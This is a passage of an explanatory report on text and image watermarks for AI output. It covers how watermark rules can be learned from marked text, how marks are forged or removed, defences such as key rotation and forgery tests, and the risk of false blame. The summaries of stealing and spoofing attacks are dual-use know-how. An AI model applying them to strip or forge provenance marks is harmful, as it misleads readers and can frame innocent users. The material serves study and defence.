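The detector is a more obvious risk than the picture. A detector that works backwards from the picture to the noise needs the generator or a good approximation of it, so a provider that gave outsiders a copy could give away part of its model. If the provider ran the detector on its own servers and returned only the result, outsiders would not receive the weights.

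No one seems to have published a case of recovering a model's weights through its watermark. Gloaguen and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Desyatirikov did not attempt it. Carlini and colleagues (2024), cited by Gloaguen and colleagues, recovered the width of a commercial model's internal representation and the weights of one of its layers through ordinary access, without using a watermark.

### Traces in models trained on marked text

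A rival can imitate a model without obtaining its weights. It collects the model's answers and trains its own model, the student, to produce similar ones. This is called distillation. Many providers want to prevent it, and a watermark can help them detect it.

The key makes some words more likely than others after a given context. If that context appears many times in the training text, the student can learn this preference and then tend to choose the same words there, even without the key or watermarking software. The provider can use its key to check whether the student's choices follow the watermark more often than expected by chance.

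*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) called this effect radioactivity and tested it by fine-tuning, or further training, existing models on instructions and answers written by another language model. The effect was detectable with a p-value below 10⁻⁵ when only 5% of the training text was watermarked, according to *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), a thesis that includes the study. A model trained without watermarked text would produce such a result less than once in 100,000 tests. Without a watermark, the same kind of detection was difficult in the most realistic conditions.

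The strength of the trace a watermark leaves in a student model depends on the watermark, the share of the training text that is marked, and the way the student is trained. The trace may be strong enough to show what the student was trained on, but too weak to be used to identify an ordinary passage as the student's.

Deliberate training can produce a much stronger mark. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) trained student models to imitate models with three kinds of watermark, and the students' own text then carried a highly detectable mark. Watermarks that changed word probabilities less took many more training examples to learn. Further training on normal text could also remove the mark, so a rival might erase the evidence unintentionally.

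The effect also occurs with recent distortion-free watermarks. *TextSeal* reports that its watermark passed to student models trained on another model's watermarked reasoning traces, the steps a model writes before its final answer. A student can learn the watermark because the provider uses the same few keys throughout the training text, so their effects do not average out.

This discloses information about the student's developer, who may never have published its training data. Only someone with the key can run the test, so in practice the original provider learns the most. A positive result would support a claim of unauthorised copying, but it would not show how the developer obtained the text. A developer that collects training data from the web can pick up watermarked text that people have posted on public sites, without querying the provider's model. To establish deliberate copying,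 the provider would need further evidence, such as records of bulk requests from an account linked to the developer.

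## Learning the secret rule from watermarked text

A student model trained on watermarked text picks up some of the watermark's word preferences without receiving the key. An outsider can also try to learn them by statistically estimating, from a provider's marked output, which words the watermark favours in which contexts. Researchers call this watermark stealing. It also matters legally, because the AI Act requires marks to be reliable. In a study of text-marking techniques, the European Commission (2026) counted "how difficult it is to learn and forge the mark" as part of reliability.

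### The key and the pattern it produces

The key is a secret number that produces the watermark's pattern. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, too many to try. In the green-list method, the pattern is a set of favoured words for each context. Someone with the key can compute the favoured words for any context, while someone who has learned part of the pattern knows them only for contexts they have seen often enough.

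Suppose an unmarked model chooses "grey" half the time after "the weather today is cold and", and the watermark raises this to 88%. In 100 marked answers that contain the phrase, "grey" will follow it about 88 times. Without a watermark, the expected count would be 50, with a standard deviation of 5, so chance could hardly explain the difference. A fixed key shifts the probabilities the same way each time the phrase appears, so each answer adds evidence.

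Distortion-free watermarks have the same weakness if the provider always uses one key, because their tilts cancel only over many keys.

None of this breaks the pseudorandom function that turns the key and the context into random-looking numbers. Knowing the function's results for some inputs does not help anyone predict its results for others, so learning that the watermark favours "grey" after "cold and" gives no clue to what it favours after "warm and". But outsiders can still learn a result that appears repeatedly in published text. To obtain the key itself, an outsider would have to break the function, steal the key from the provider's servers or get it from an insider.

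An incomplete table can still help detect the watermark. In the earlier green-list example, a marked passage of T tokens had an average score of 0.3√T. For someone who knows the favoured words at only a share s of the positions, the average is 0.3√(sT). If s is 30%, a 200-token passage scores 2.3 on average instead of 4.2, and 2.3 is about the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate. A passage of about 670 tokens would bring the average back to 4.2.

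### What the stealing studies found

In an early attempt in 2023, Sadasivan and colleagues sent a million queries to a watermarked model to estimate its green-list watermark, according to *Breaking Distortion-free Watermarks in Large Language Models* (Reynolds, He and colleagues, 2025). *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024) showed that an attacker could learn a usable approximation of a watermark's rule for less than $50, then use it to forge and remove marks with an average success rate above 80%. Reynolds and colleagues report that this method took about 30,000 queries and needed neither the detector nor unmarked answers from the same model.

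Jovanović and colleagues studied watermarks that other researchers had considered safe, and their result undermined claims that such schemes were ready for use. But they focused on variants of the green list, and no large provider that watermarks text says it uses one.

#### A distortion-free scheme

Reynolds and colleagues studied a distortion-free method that Kuditipudi and colleagues had proposed. Its secret consists of a random ordering of the vocabulary and a list of random numbers between 0 and 1. A token's position in the text, rather than the words before it, determines which number the software uses. The software uses these values directly to choose words, without a pseudorandom function, so an outsider who estimates them has recovered the secret itself and not just a table of its effects. The outsider may instead recover a version with the ordering reversed and every number ξ replaced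 by 1 − ξ, which works equally well because it produces exactly the same text.

The study's assumptions favor the outsider, who knows which method the provider uses, sees the probabilities of the most likely words and can query a public detector that returns a p-value. The study also assumes that the provider never changes its secret. In the version it describes, every response starts at the same place in the list, which makes the outsider's task easier than a random start would.

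Reynolds and colleagues tested four open models with 125 million to 8 billion parameters, forging 100 texts of 50 tokens for each. When they used only half of the vocabulary ordering, the median forged text had a p-value of 0.0001, the same as genuine watermarked text. With a quarter of the ordering, the median text still passed the detector's test, but many failed.

The number of queries required is unclear. The paper gives tens of thousands for a full recovery in one place and fewer than 100 in another. It also gives a growth rate proportional to V log V for a vocabulary of V tokens. Taken literally, with base-2 logarithms, that is about 480,000 queries for a vocabulary of 32,000. A partial recovery would take fewer.

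The genuine marked texts also had three to fifteen times the perplexity of the unmarked ones. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and a distortion-free watermark should leave it about the same. The two sets may therefore have differed in more than the watermark, and the experiment may not show how the scheme would behave in a real product.

#### Adaptive stealing

*Beyond A Fixed Seal* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent of these studies and the most relevant to commercial watermarks because it tests SynthID-Text. It also tests the green-list method and Unbiased, a distortion-free research scheme. The outsider has 10,000 marked texts and unlimited unmarked text, but doesn't know the key or the settings and can't use the detector. The watermarked models were OPT-2.7b and Llama3-8b.

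Earlier methods made one guess about how the watermark uses the preceding words and applied it throughout. Zhang and colleagues keep several guesses and choose among them at each word. To measure how much of the rule they had learned, they had another model write 200-token texts that imitated the watermark, and counted how many the real detector accepted at a 1% false-positive rate. The ranges cover two watermarked models and two sets of prompts.

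| Watermark | Genuine marked text accepted | Imitations accepted, 2024 method | Imitations accepted, 2026 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 100% | 6–19% | 36–48% |
| SynthID-Text | 100% | 2–4% | 4–13% |
| Unbiased | 97–100% | 5–9% | 18–20% |

The 2024 method did much worse here than in its original paper, where its success rate was over 80%. Zhang and colleagues deliberately gave it fewer marked texts than it was designed for, and the two papers measured success under different conditions. Such success rates depend on the experiment as well as the watermark. Against the green list, the new method needed only 2,000 texts to match the old one's results with 10,000.

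SynthID-Text leaked the least, although its imitations passed as watermarked more often than the 1% expected of unmarked text. The experiment doesn't show whether the tournament or some other setting made it harder to learn. SynthID-Text is the only scheme in these experiments that a large provider says it uses, but Zhang and colleagues tested the version in MarkLLM, an open-source research toolkit, and did not test Gemini or Claude.

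### Short and long windows

A watermark's window is the number of preceding tokens it uses. A short window makes the watermark more robust to editing but also makes its pattern easier to learn, because the same contexts come up more often.

If an outsider has 10,000 watermarked answers of 200 tokens each, they have two million tokens to learn from. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of one token, there are 50,000 possible contexts, and the outsider sees each one 40 times on average. With a window of four, there are 50,000⁴ possible contexts (about 6 × 10¹⁸), and almost none of them will appear even once. The table also includes the variant that uses one green list for the whole text, which has a window of zero.

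| Window | Possible contexts | Average sightings of each | Evidence left after replacing 10% of tokens | After replacing 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 tokens | 1 | 2,000,000 | 90% | 75% |
| 1 token | 50,000 | 40 | 81% | 56% |
| 4 tokens | 6 × 10¹⁸ | practically 0 | 59% | 24% |

These averages overstate how well a long window protects the rule, because language is repetitive. A phrase such as "at the end of" may appear hundreds of times in two million tokens, so an outsider could learn which tokens the watermark favors after it. But most of a text consists of rarer sequences, for which the outsider would have no useful evidence.

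The length of the window also matters less than how the software uses it. Zhang and colleagues varied the window of the green-list method from one to four tokens and reported the AUC, the chance that an imitation scores higher than an unmarked text. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.91 with a window of one, 0.86 with two, 0.89 with three and 0.61 with four.

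The detailed results suggest that the last drop occurred because the method looked back only three tokens, not because of the longer window itself. In the variant tested, a single token at the far end of the window seems to determine the green list, so there were only as many contexts as tokens in the vocabulary, whatever the window's length. When the outsider guessed correctly which token mattered, the AUC was 0.99 for windows of one, two and three tokens. With a window of four, the deciding token was outside the range the method covered. A provider gains the protection in the table above only if every token in the window affects the green list.

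### Defences and their costs

A longer window is the simplest defence, but it makes the watermark less robust. OpenAI's watermark already survives editing poorly, so the company may be reluctant to weaken it further.

#### Several keys

A provider can also choose at random among several keys. Suppose it has 16, and each one moves the probability of "grey" from 50% to either 88% or 12%. When an outsider pools the answers, these shifts largely cancel, typically leaving a shift of 38/√16, or 9.5 percentage points. The number of observations needed grows with the inverse square of the shift, so the outsider needs about 16 times as many as with a single key. They also learn only a blend of the keys, which matches no single key well.

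As in the search for a user's key, the detector has to try every key, so it needs a stricter threshold. With 16 keys and an overall false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold rises from 2.3 to about 3.2. In the green-list example, a typical marked passage must then be about 116 tokens long to reach the threshold, up from 60.

Mistral's watermark design varies the keys to keep repeated answers diverse, and the company tested it with up to 64 sets of eight keys. Varying the keys may also make the secret rule harder to steal, but Mistral's announcement does not quantify this effect.

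#### Private randomness

Reynolds and colleagues suggest adding randomness as a defence, so that the key no longer fully determines each choice. OpenAI's entropy budget does this, as does an option in Mistral's design that mixes private noise into the keyed numbers. In the earlier 70–30 example, the key shifts an even choice by 20 percentage points, compared with 50 in Aaronson's method. By the same inverse-square rule, the smaller shift would take about six times as many observations to learn. The smaller shift also gives the provider's detector less evidence.

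#### Key rotation

Rotation means replacing the key at intervals, which limits how much text anyone can collect under one key. Reynolds and colleagues suggest it for future work but did not test it. Rotation would have to be frequent to be effective. A customer who requests seven answers a minute has more than 10,000 within a day, as many as Zhang and colleagues used, so changing the key monthly would not prevent collection on that scale.

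Old text keeps its old mark, so the provider has to store every key it has used. Monthly rotation produces 60 keys in five years. Testing all of them at an overall false-positive rate of 1% raises the text length needed in the green-list example to about 143 tokens, unless the provider knows the date of the text and can try fewer keys. If somebody may have learned a key, the provider can either retire it and no longer recognise text from that period, or keep it and have the detector go on accepting new text that imitates the old pattern.

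#### Redundant keys

Shen, Huang and Wan (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Watermark Resilience Against Both Scrubbing and Spoofing Attacks*, try to avoid having to choose between short and long windows. In their design, several tokens in the window can each support detection on their own, so editing one of them doesn't necessarily destroy the evidence.

In an idealised calculation where someone replaces a quarter of the tokens at random, an ordinary window of four, which needs all four preceding tokens intact, keeps 24% of the evidence. If any one of the four were enough, the share would be 0.75 × (1 − 0.25⁴), or about 75%. A real scheme would gain less. Accepting several routes to a match also gives unmarked text more ways to match by chance, so the detector's threshold has to account for this.

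### What is known about commercial watermarks

Google has published the SynthID-Text method and its code but not the keys that Gemini uses. The watermark is designed to stay secret even when the method is public, as long as the keys stay private. Publication does spare outsiders from guessing how the watermark works, and it lets researchers measure leakage on open models.

Less is public about Claude. Anthropic says that its version of SynthID-Text combines the key with "a few words that come before", which suggests a short window but gives no number. Every's *Claude’s Text Watermark, Explained* (2026) notes that the company has not published its exact production settings. Desyatirikov's audit found that the window is at most 14 tokens, if the variation it measured came from the watermark. If several Claude models share keys, as the audit suggested, a rule learned from one model would work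 for the others too, and Anthropic would have to replace the key on all of them at once.

The audit did not extract Claude's rule. It covered only nine contexts, and a usable table would need to cover a large share of the contexts in ordinary prose.

Su Weijie, an OpenAI researcher and the corresponding author on the textGrain technical report, has said that the algorithm will become open source, 樊 reported in October. OpenAI also promised to add details to the report, according to Rijo. Once the code is available, researchers can test how quickly textGrain's pattern can be learned. No such test seems to have appeared yet.

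There also seems to be no public report, as of December 2026, that anyone has extracted the key or a working approximation of the rule from Gemini, Claude or ChatGPT. This is only modest reassurance, because Claude's text watermark is less than four months old, OpenAI's is two months old, and someone who succeeded might not announce it. Restricted access to the detectors also makes it hard for outsiders to confirm what they have learned.

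### What an extracted rule would expose

Someone who had learned the rule could detect the provider's mark without permission. If Anthropic refused an employer access to its detector, the employer could use the learned rule to test job applications for signs of Claude, and the applicants would have no way of knowing. The results would be less reliable than the official detector's, because an incomplete table misses more marked text and the employer might set a careless threshold.

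Someone who learned the rule could also forge the mark and remove it more easily. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, a paraphrasing program alone reduced detection of marked text to between 3% and 27%, depending on the watermark, the model and the prompts. When the program also used the learned pattern, detection fell to between 0% and 4%, roughly the level for unmarked text.

A shared key or a learned table of word preferences would not expose anyone's conversations, because neither contains prompts, answers or account details, and neither gives access to the provider's servers.

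Learning the rule could reveal information about users if the watermark identifies them. An outsider who learned the pattern of one customer's key, for example from that customer's published articles, might recognise the customer's anonymous writing. If the watermark carried a user number, someone with the key could read that number.

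## Forged marks and false blame

Forgery, also known as spoofing, means putting a provider's mark on content that the provider's model did not produce. Someone who has learned part of the provider's watermark rule can do this by writing text that the provider's detector accepts. A forger might want to embarrass the provider or, if the mark identifies users, incriminate a customer.

A false positive looks the same as a forgery to whoever runs the detector, but it happens by accident. The provider can calculate how often unmarked text will resemble marked text, but not how often forgery will occur. A detector with a false-positive rate of one in a million may still accept a good forgery every time, because the forger put the pattern there deliberately.

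People can also misuse a genuine mark. If a press office has Claude translate its own release, as in the example from Axios, a rival could present the watermark as evidence that a machine invented the contents, even though Claude only translated them.

### Small edits that reverse the meaning

A forger who doesn't know the watermark's rule can still take a marked text and change a few words, relying on the watermark to survive the edit. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) call this "piggyback" spoofing in *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks*.

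Suppose a model summarises an inquiry in 200 tokens and writes that the director "did not take the money". Someone replaces "not" with "indeed" and publishes the result. As in the earlier green-list example, the original passage has 130 green tokens and a score of 4.24. If the watermark uses the four preceding tokens, the edit affects the evidence at five positions. Even if all five change from green to red, the score falls only to (125 − 100) / 7.07 = 3.54. Unmarked text scores that high about once in 5,000 passages, so the detector still reports the mark, although the model didn't write the word that defames the director.

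A more robust watermark makes this problem worse because it survives more edits. File signatures avoid the problem because changing a single letter makes the check fail, but plain text can't carry a signature.

### A test for forged text

Writing entirely new text with a provider's mark is harder. In the stealing studies, an imitation counted as successful if it passed the ordinary detector, but Gloaguen and colleagues found that such a forgery can still differ measurably from genuine marked text.

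The difference comes from gaps in what the forger has learned. A forger who has studied a collection of marked text knows which words the watermark favours after the phrases in that collection, but has to guess after other phrases. Forged text therefore tends to contain more green tokens in common word sequences than in rare ones. The provider's software computes the green list from the key each time, so the list does not depend on how common a phrase is.

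The test gives each token in a text two values. The first, x, is 1 if the token is green and 0 if it is red, and y measures how common the token and its context are in ordinary web text. The provider then calculates the correlation S between x and y. In the simplest case, genuine text has no correlation, and for a text of T tokens the quantity

Z = √T × S

follows a standard normal distribution. With a 1% limit on false alarms, the provider calls a text forged if Z is above 2.58 or below −2.58. A correlation of 0.1 gives a Z of 2.2 for 500 tokens, which is too low, but 4.5 for 2,000 tokens, which is well above the limit.

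Genuine text can also have a correlation, because common phrases often leave the model only one plausible next word, and the watermark can't make that word green. To correct for this, the provider prompts its model with the first 25 tokens of the suspicious text to write a comparable passage, then checks whether the two correlations differ by more than chance would explain.

Gloaguen and colleagues watermarked the output of Llama 2 7B with green lists and forged the watermark in two ways. "Stealing", the 2024 method of Jovanović and colleagues, estimated the favoured words from 30,000 marked samples of 800 tokens each. "Distillation" trained a student model on 640,000 marked samples of 256 tokens each. The researchers joined forged texts to reach the lengths in the table and kept only those that the ordinary detector accepted as marked. The table shows the share of these forgeries that their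 test caught when it was set to call at most 1% of genuine marked texts forged.

| Forgery method | Watermark's window | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing | 1 token | 62% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Stealing | 2 tokens | 16% | 37% | 73% | 91% |
| Stealing | 3 tokens | 47% | 85% | 99% | 100% |
| Distillation | 1 token | 48% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
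| Distillation | 2 tokens | 57% | 91% | 100% | 100% |

The three-token experiment used a stronger watermark, so the rows do not isolate the effect of window length. Distillation could not reliably forge watermarks that use a three-token window.

The test works well on texts of 3,000 tokens, but that is about 2,250 words, far more than most letters or posts. A provider can reach that length by combining several texts from the same source. With a single short text, the test is better at exposing a forgery than at confirming that the text is genuine. For example, an investigator might consider a 500-token text equally likely to be forged or genuine. At the lowest detection rate in the table, a positive result would raise the probability of forgery from 50% to 94%, while a negative result would lower it only to 46%. With 3,000 tokens, a negative result would lower it to 8%.

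The provider also needs its key to run the test, which can't help if the key has leaked, because the forger can then reproduce the watermark exactly. The test probably wouldn't expose the altered inquiry summary either. Gloaguen and colleagues found that human edits to genuine marked text did not cause extra false alarms, so a text with one changed word should pass as genuine.

They report that the test also works on Aaronson's method and on the distortion-free scheme by Kuditipudi and colleagues, but they offer no theoretical guarantee that it will expose a forgery. They expect that forgers who learn the rule adaptively might avoid leaving the same traces. The adaptive stealing method by Zhang and colleagues could test this, though it learns from a limited collection of text and may leave similar gaps.

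### Forged image watermarks

A forger can copy some image watermarks onto other pictures using only one marked picture. *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues, 2025) shows this for watermarks that place a pattern in the generator's starting noise. Its attacks transferred the mark to real photographs and to newly generated pictures without using the provider's own generator. *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (Souček and colleagues, 2025) shows the same for watermarks that software adds to a finished image.

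The stealing experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues, by comparison, used 24 million tokens of marked text. A passage of text reveals the rule only for the phrases it contains, whereas a single picture can contain the whole pattern. If that pattern includes a user's number, another picture with the pattern copied onto it would point to the same user.

These experiments used published research schemes, so they don't show whether anyone can forge SynthID in images from ChatGPT or Gemini. OpenAI's images normally also carry a C2PA record, which a forger couldn't produce by copying the watermark. But a missing record wouldn't expose the forgery, because a screenshot of a genuine OpenAI image has no record either.

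### A genuine signature on a false picture

To forge a C2PA signature directly, someone would have to break the cryptography or steal a private key. It can be easier to get a genuine device to sign false content, as happened with a Nikon camera in 2025.

On 27 August that year, Nikon released software that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs under the C2PA standard. The photographer Adam Horshack discovered that the camera would also sign pictures it had not taken. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), he first got it to sign an image from a camera that had no certificate. He later got it to put a genuine signature on an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane.

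Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service. Later that month it told users it would invalidate every certificate it had issued. This also affected honest photographers, because Nikon said the credentials on their existing images could no longer serve as proof of provenance. The flaw had been present since the launch, so even the earliest signatures were not safe.

Revocation did not solve the problem immediately. A camera that already had a certificate could keep signing pictures until its owner connected it to Nikon's online service. Checking tools could look for revoked certificates but did not do so by default, so they kept accepting the false pictures. When Horshack turned this check on, his pictures failed it. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* concluded that a permanent fix would probably require new camera software.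 The signing service was still disabled on 25 August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026).

Other manufacturers have tried to make false content harder to sign. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* describes a check that the camera captured a real, three-dimensional subject and not a flat picture on a screen. The check could expose someone who photographs an AI image on a monitor, but it might not help if, as with the pug, a flaw lets someone feed image data into the camera without photographing anything.

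### What Anthropic and OpenAI say a mark proves

Anthropic says a detected mark means the content "may have been processed by Claude" and that the signal is "not fully conclusive". OpenAI is firmer about images and audio, saying that a signal "indicates that the content was generated by, or exported from, OpenAI tools".

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What does a text watermark show? | That Claude was "likely involved" at some point | That the detector found an OpenAI watermark |
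| What does a mark on a file show? | That Claude processed the file | That OpenAI's tools generated or exported the content |
| Does it show how much AI wrote? | No, since writing and heavy editing look alike | No, for text |
| Does it show that nobody edited the content later? | No | No, for images and audio |
| Does it identify the user? | No | No |

Some of Anthropic's caution is specific to text, where the watermark is statistical evidence. A valid signature on a file is much stronger evidence of who signed it. OpenAI's statement about images covers both signatures and watermarks, so a forged image watermark would make the statement false. The statement is still accurate for material that a person created and OpenAI's software only saved, because it says "exported from".

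Statements about OpenAI's text watermark are more cautious. Xiang Li, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania and first author of the textGrain report, told 樊 that a text watermark can only provide a lead in tracing where a text came from. Rijo reports that OpenAI has kept its text detector off the public web because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives".

Anthropic's two guides and OpenAI's help page for images and audio don't mention forgery. Anthropic gives innocent reasons for caution, such as translation and later changes by someone else. The warning about later changes covers the altered inquiry summary, but neither guide warns that someone might have imitated the mark on a text Claude never processed. Anthropic says it applies the watermark only when Claude was involved, but that describes its own software and doesn't rule out an imitation by someone else.

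### A defamatory text with a provider's mark

A forger can frame someone with a mark only if the forger can get it onto the content, observers treat it as proof, and the accused can't rebut it. The likelihood depends on whether the accused is a provider or one of its customers.

Suppose an anonymous post of 400 tokens (about 300 words) accuses a hospital director of theft. A newspaper with access to a provider's detector finds the watermark in the post and reports that the provider's model invented the accusation, which the provider denies.

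The forger could have learned to imitate the watermark and written the post that way, but nobody is publicly known to have learned the rule behind a large provider's text watermark. A forger without access to the detector also wouldn't know which imitations had succeeded. Altering a genuine answer is much more realistic because it doesn't require learning anything about the watermark.

Whether observers treat the mark as proof depends partly on how the newspaper reports it. The provider's wording would support reporting that its model had probably processed the text, but not that the model had made the accusation. Readers may miss the difference, particularly if the headline leaves it out.

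To defend itself, the provider can search its logs and may find the original answer, in which the director did not take the money. If its model never wrote anything similar, a complete log would show that too. The test for learned forgeries is less useful here because the post is shorter than any text in the published results. If the provider has deleted the conversation, it may have no good evidence.

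The newspaper would also have to trust the provider's account. *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, an article by the American law firm ArentFox Schiff, points out that only the provider with the secret key can run its test, and that nobody can independently confirm the result. The provider could therefore also claim that somebody had forged the mark when its model did write the accusation. Gloaguen and colleagues mention both reputational damage to providers and the use of possible forgery to evade accountability.

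A forger can therefore frame a provider, but a provider that keeps good records has a reasonable chance of clearing its name. Its main difficulty is persuading people who cannot check those records.

### A user mark that points at an innocent customer

A customer is in a weaker position. Suppose a company runs its own writing assistant and gives each of its 1,000 employees a separate watermark key. Alice uses the assistant to write a 250-token memo about a supplier. A colleague changes one sentence so that it discloses a confidential price and sends the memo anonymously to a competitor. When the company tests the leaked text against every key, only Alice's matches.

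The colleague needed only one memo that Alice had sent to the whole team. Forging a completely new text in her name would be much harder, because the forger would need a large collection of text marked with her key. If Alice published 2,000 marked tokens a day, she would need about 33 years to produce the 24 million tokens used in the stealing experiment. Later methods needed far less text, so an employee who publishes a lot could still be at risk.

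Observers are also more likely to treat this match as proof. In the earlier calculation, a search of 1,000 keys produced only 0.001 wrong matches on average, but that figure counts only accidental matches. It doesn't cover matches caused by a deliberate edit like the colleague's. A manager who overlooks this might conclude that Alice is 99.9% certain to be guilty.

Alice has no access to the key, the detector or the logs. Her best defence is the original memo in her sent mail, which would show that someone changed it, but not who. If she had deleted it and the company kept no logs, she would have little except her word. The test for forged text wouldn't help, because the assistant wrote nearly all of the memo. A policy of quickly deleting conversations normally protects employees' privacy, but in this case it could remove the evidence that would clear her.

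The argument that forged marks could be used to frame people is strongest for marks that identify users, because the forger needs little skill, the match looks precise, and the accused depends on records that someone else controls. No large provider that watermarks text says it uses such marks.

### Detection and attribution

Zhao and colleagues distinguish between using a watermark for detection, which means telling AI-generated content from human work, and for attribution, which means linking content to a specific source, such as a model, or a user if the mark carries that information. They say attribution can help establish whether a model produced harmful content that people ascribe to it. They also list resistance to forgery as a separate requirement from accurate detection, and the European Commission likewise assesses the two separately for text.

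A watermark can correctly identify a text as AI-generated but lead people to blame the wrong model. In experiments by Gloaguen and colleagues, two other language models, Mistral 7B and Pythia 1.4B, wrote forged texts carrying the watermark of Llama 2.

The two uses also require different amounts of evidence. A website that wrongly labels a post as AI-generated can remove the label, but wrongly dismissing Alice does much greater harm and is harder to undo. Attribution therefore needs stronger evidence, yet the possibility of forgery limits how much a match can prove.

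Bayes' rule shows the size of this effect. Let a be the chance that an innocent person's key matches by accident, and f the chance that somebody has forged or misused that person's mark. If the test finds 90% of the texts that carry a given employee's mark, then

odds of guilt after the match = 0.9 / (a + f) × odds of guilt before the match

Suppose Alice was no more suspicious than any of the other 999 employees before the test, so the odds were 1 to 999. The accidental match rate a is one in a million.

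| Chance of forgery or misuse, f | Probability that Alice is guilty after a match |
|---|---|
| None | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 47% |

A longer text or a stricter threshold can reduce a to any level the company chooses, but neither reduces f. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of forgery, Alice would be slightly more likely to be innocent than guilty after a match, even if accidental matches never occurred. The company would need separate evidence, such as a log entry for the altered sentence or a record of who contacted the competitor.

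Nobody knows the real value of f. It is probably very low for everyday text, where forgery brings little benefit, and higher for text that could end someone's career. An employer or a court is most likely to rely on a user mark in those cases.

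## What cryptography can guarantee, and which guarantees conflict

The experiments on stealing and forging watermarks measured what particular methods achieved, and a better method might achieve more. Cryptographers try to rule out whole classes of attack. They describe an attack as a game between a provider and an adversary, then prove that no adversary with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning. Each proof depends on an assumption, usually that some mathematical problem is too hard to solve, and it covers only the moves the game allows.

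### Five properties as games

In each game, the provider picks a secret key at random. M is the unmarked model, Wat is the same model with its watermark, and Det(x) is the detector's answer for a text x. The adversary A can usually send prompts, and Q is the set of watermarked answers A receives. The security parameter λ is roughly the length of the key in bits, and negl(λ) is a probability, such as 2^(−λ), that shrinks faster than any inverse power of λ as the key gets longer.

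In the game for undetectability, the adversary can query the ordinary model and a second system, which is either the same model again or its watermarked version. They have to guess which it is. The watermark is undetectable if the second system's identity makes almost no difference to how often they answer "marked":

|Pr[A(M, Wat) = "marked"] − Pr[A(M, M) = "marked"]| ≤ negl(λ)

Undetectability protects users from a loss of quality, because an adversary could use any measurable loss to tell watermarked output from unwatermarked output. Zhao and colleagues note that it also prevents anyone from learning the watermark's key from its output. Anyone who learned the key could run the detector and tell the two apart.

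Soundness protects people who write without AI. The adversary has to choose a text without any knowledge of the key, and wins if the detector flags it. For every fixed text x, the probability over all possible keys must satisfy

Pr[Det(x) = yes] ≤ negl(λ)

The same limit applies to a sonnet, a tax form and an essay by someone writing in a second language, so the detector cannot systematically penalise one kind of writing. But the guarantee assumes that the text is independent of the key. Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026), in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, point out that the guarantee does not cover someone who honestly uses a marked answer and rewrites most of it. As marked text spreads, even writing done without AI may pick up some of its patterns.

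Robustness protects readers who rely on the detector. The adversary edits a marked answer and wins if the result is still close to the original but the detector misses it:

Pr[x is close to an answer in Q, and Det(x) = no] ≤ negl(λ)

Each scheme defines "close" in its own way, such as by a maximum share of replaced words, and counts only answers with enough entropy. Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach (2024), in *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*, explain the entropy requirement with the example of a user who asks for the text of the Gettysburg Address. A sound detector must not flag that speech, so a model that recites it correctly can't watermark it.

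Unforgeability protects the provider. The adversary collects marked answers and wins by producing a different text that the provider's test, Attr, attributes to the model:

Pr[x is not in Q, and Attr(x) = yes] ≤ negl(λ)

Public detectability protects readers who don't want to depend on the provider. The provider uses a secret key to make marks and publishes a different key, pk, for checking them. Forgery must remain infeasible even for an adversary who has the public key:

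Pr[x is not in Q, and Det(pk, x) = yes] ≤ negl(λ), where A knows pk

Zhao and colleagues caution that researchers use "publicly detectable" loosely. A provider that cares only about quality and low error rates could make its watermark publicly detectable by publishing its one secret key, but then anyone could also produce the watermark.

### An undetectable watermark for text

Even a distortion-free watermark fails the undetectability game if it uses one fixed key, because repeated answers become similar. To pass, the software needs fresh pseudorandom numbers for every answer, and the detector must later reconstruct them from the text alone.

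Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, solved this problem by deriving the fresh numbers from the answer. The software writes the opening with ordinary random draws and no watermark. For each word w, it adds −log₂ P(w) to a running total called the empirical entropy, so a word with a probability of 1/2 adds one bit and a word with a probability of 1/8 adds three. Once the total passes a threshold, the opening becomes a seed. A pseudorandom function then computes the numbers for the following words from the secret key, the seed and the position in the text.

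With a threshold of 128 bits, two answers have at most a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of sharing an opening. Even among a trillion answers, the chance that any two share an opening is below 1 in 100 trillion. Each answer therefore gets its own numbers, so an outsider has no repeated pattern to study.

The method treats text as a string of bits, about 17 per token for a vocabulary the size of GPT-4's. If the model gives the next bit a probability p of being 1, and the pseudorandom number is u, the software writes 1 when u ≤ p. The detector scores a 1 as ln(1/u) and a 0 as ln(1/(1−u)). Christ and colleagues show that the score of a bit averages 1 in unmarked text, while in marked text

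average score = 1 + ln 2 × H(p)

Here H(p) is the entropy of the choice. An even choice averages 1.69 and a 90–10 choice 1.33. A bit that is certain averages 1 and carries no signal. The detector has no record of which part of the text served as the seed, so it tries every stretch. A 200-token passage has about 3,400 bits and nearly six million possible stretches.

Like much of modern cryptography, the proof of undetectability assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. It assumes nothing about the model or the text.

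Detection does require entropy. A passage of L bits needs an empirical entropy of about cλ√L, where c is a constant. If each bit of text contributes h bits of entropy on average, the passage qualifies once

hL ≥ cλ√L, or L ≥ (cλ/h)²

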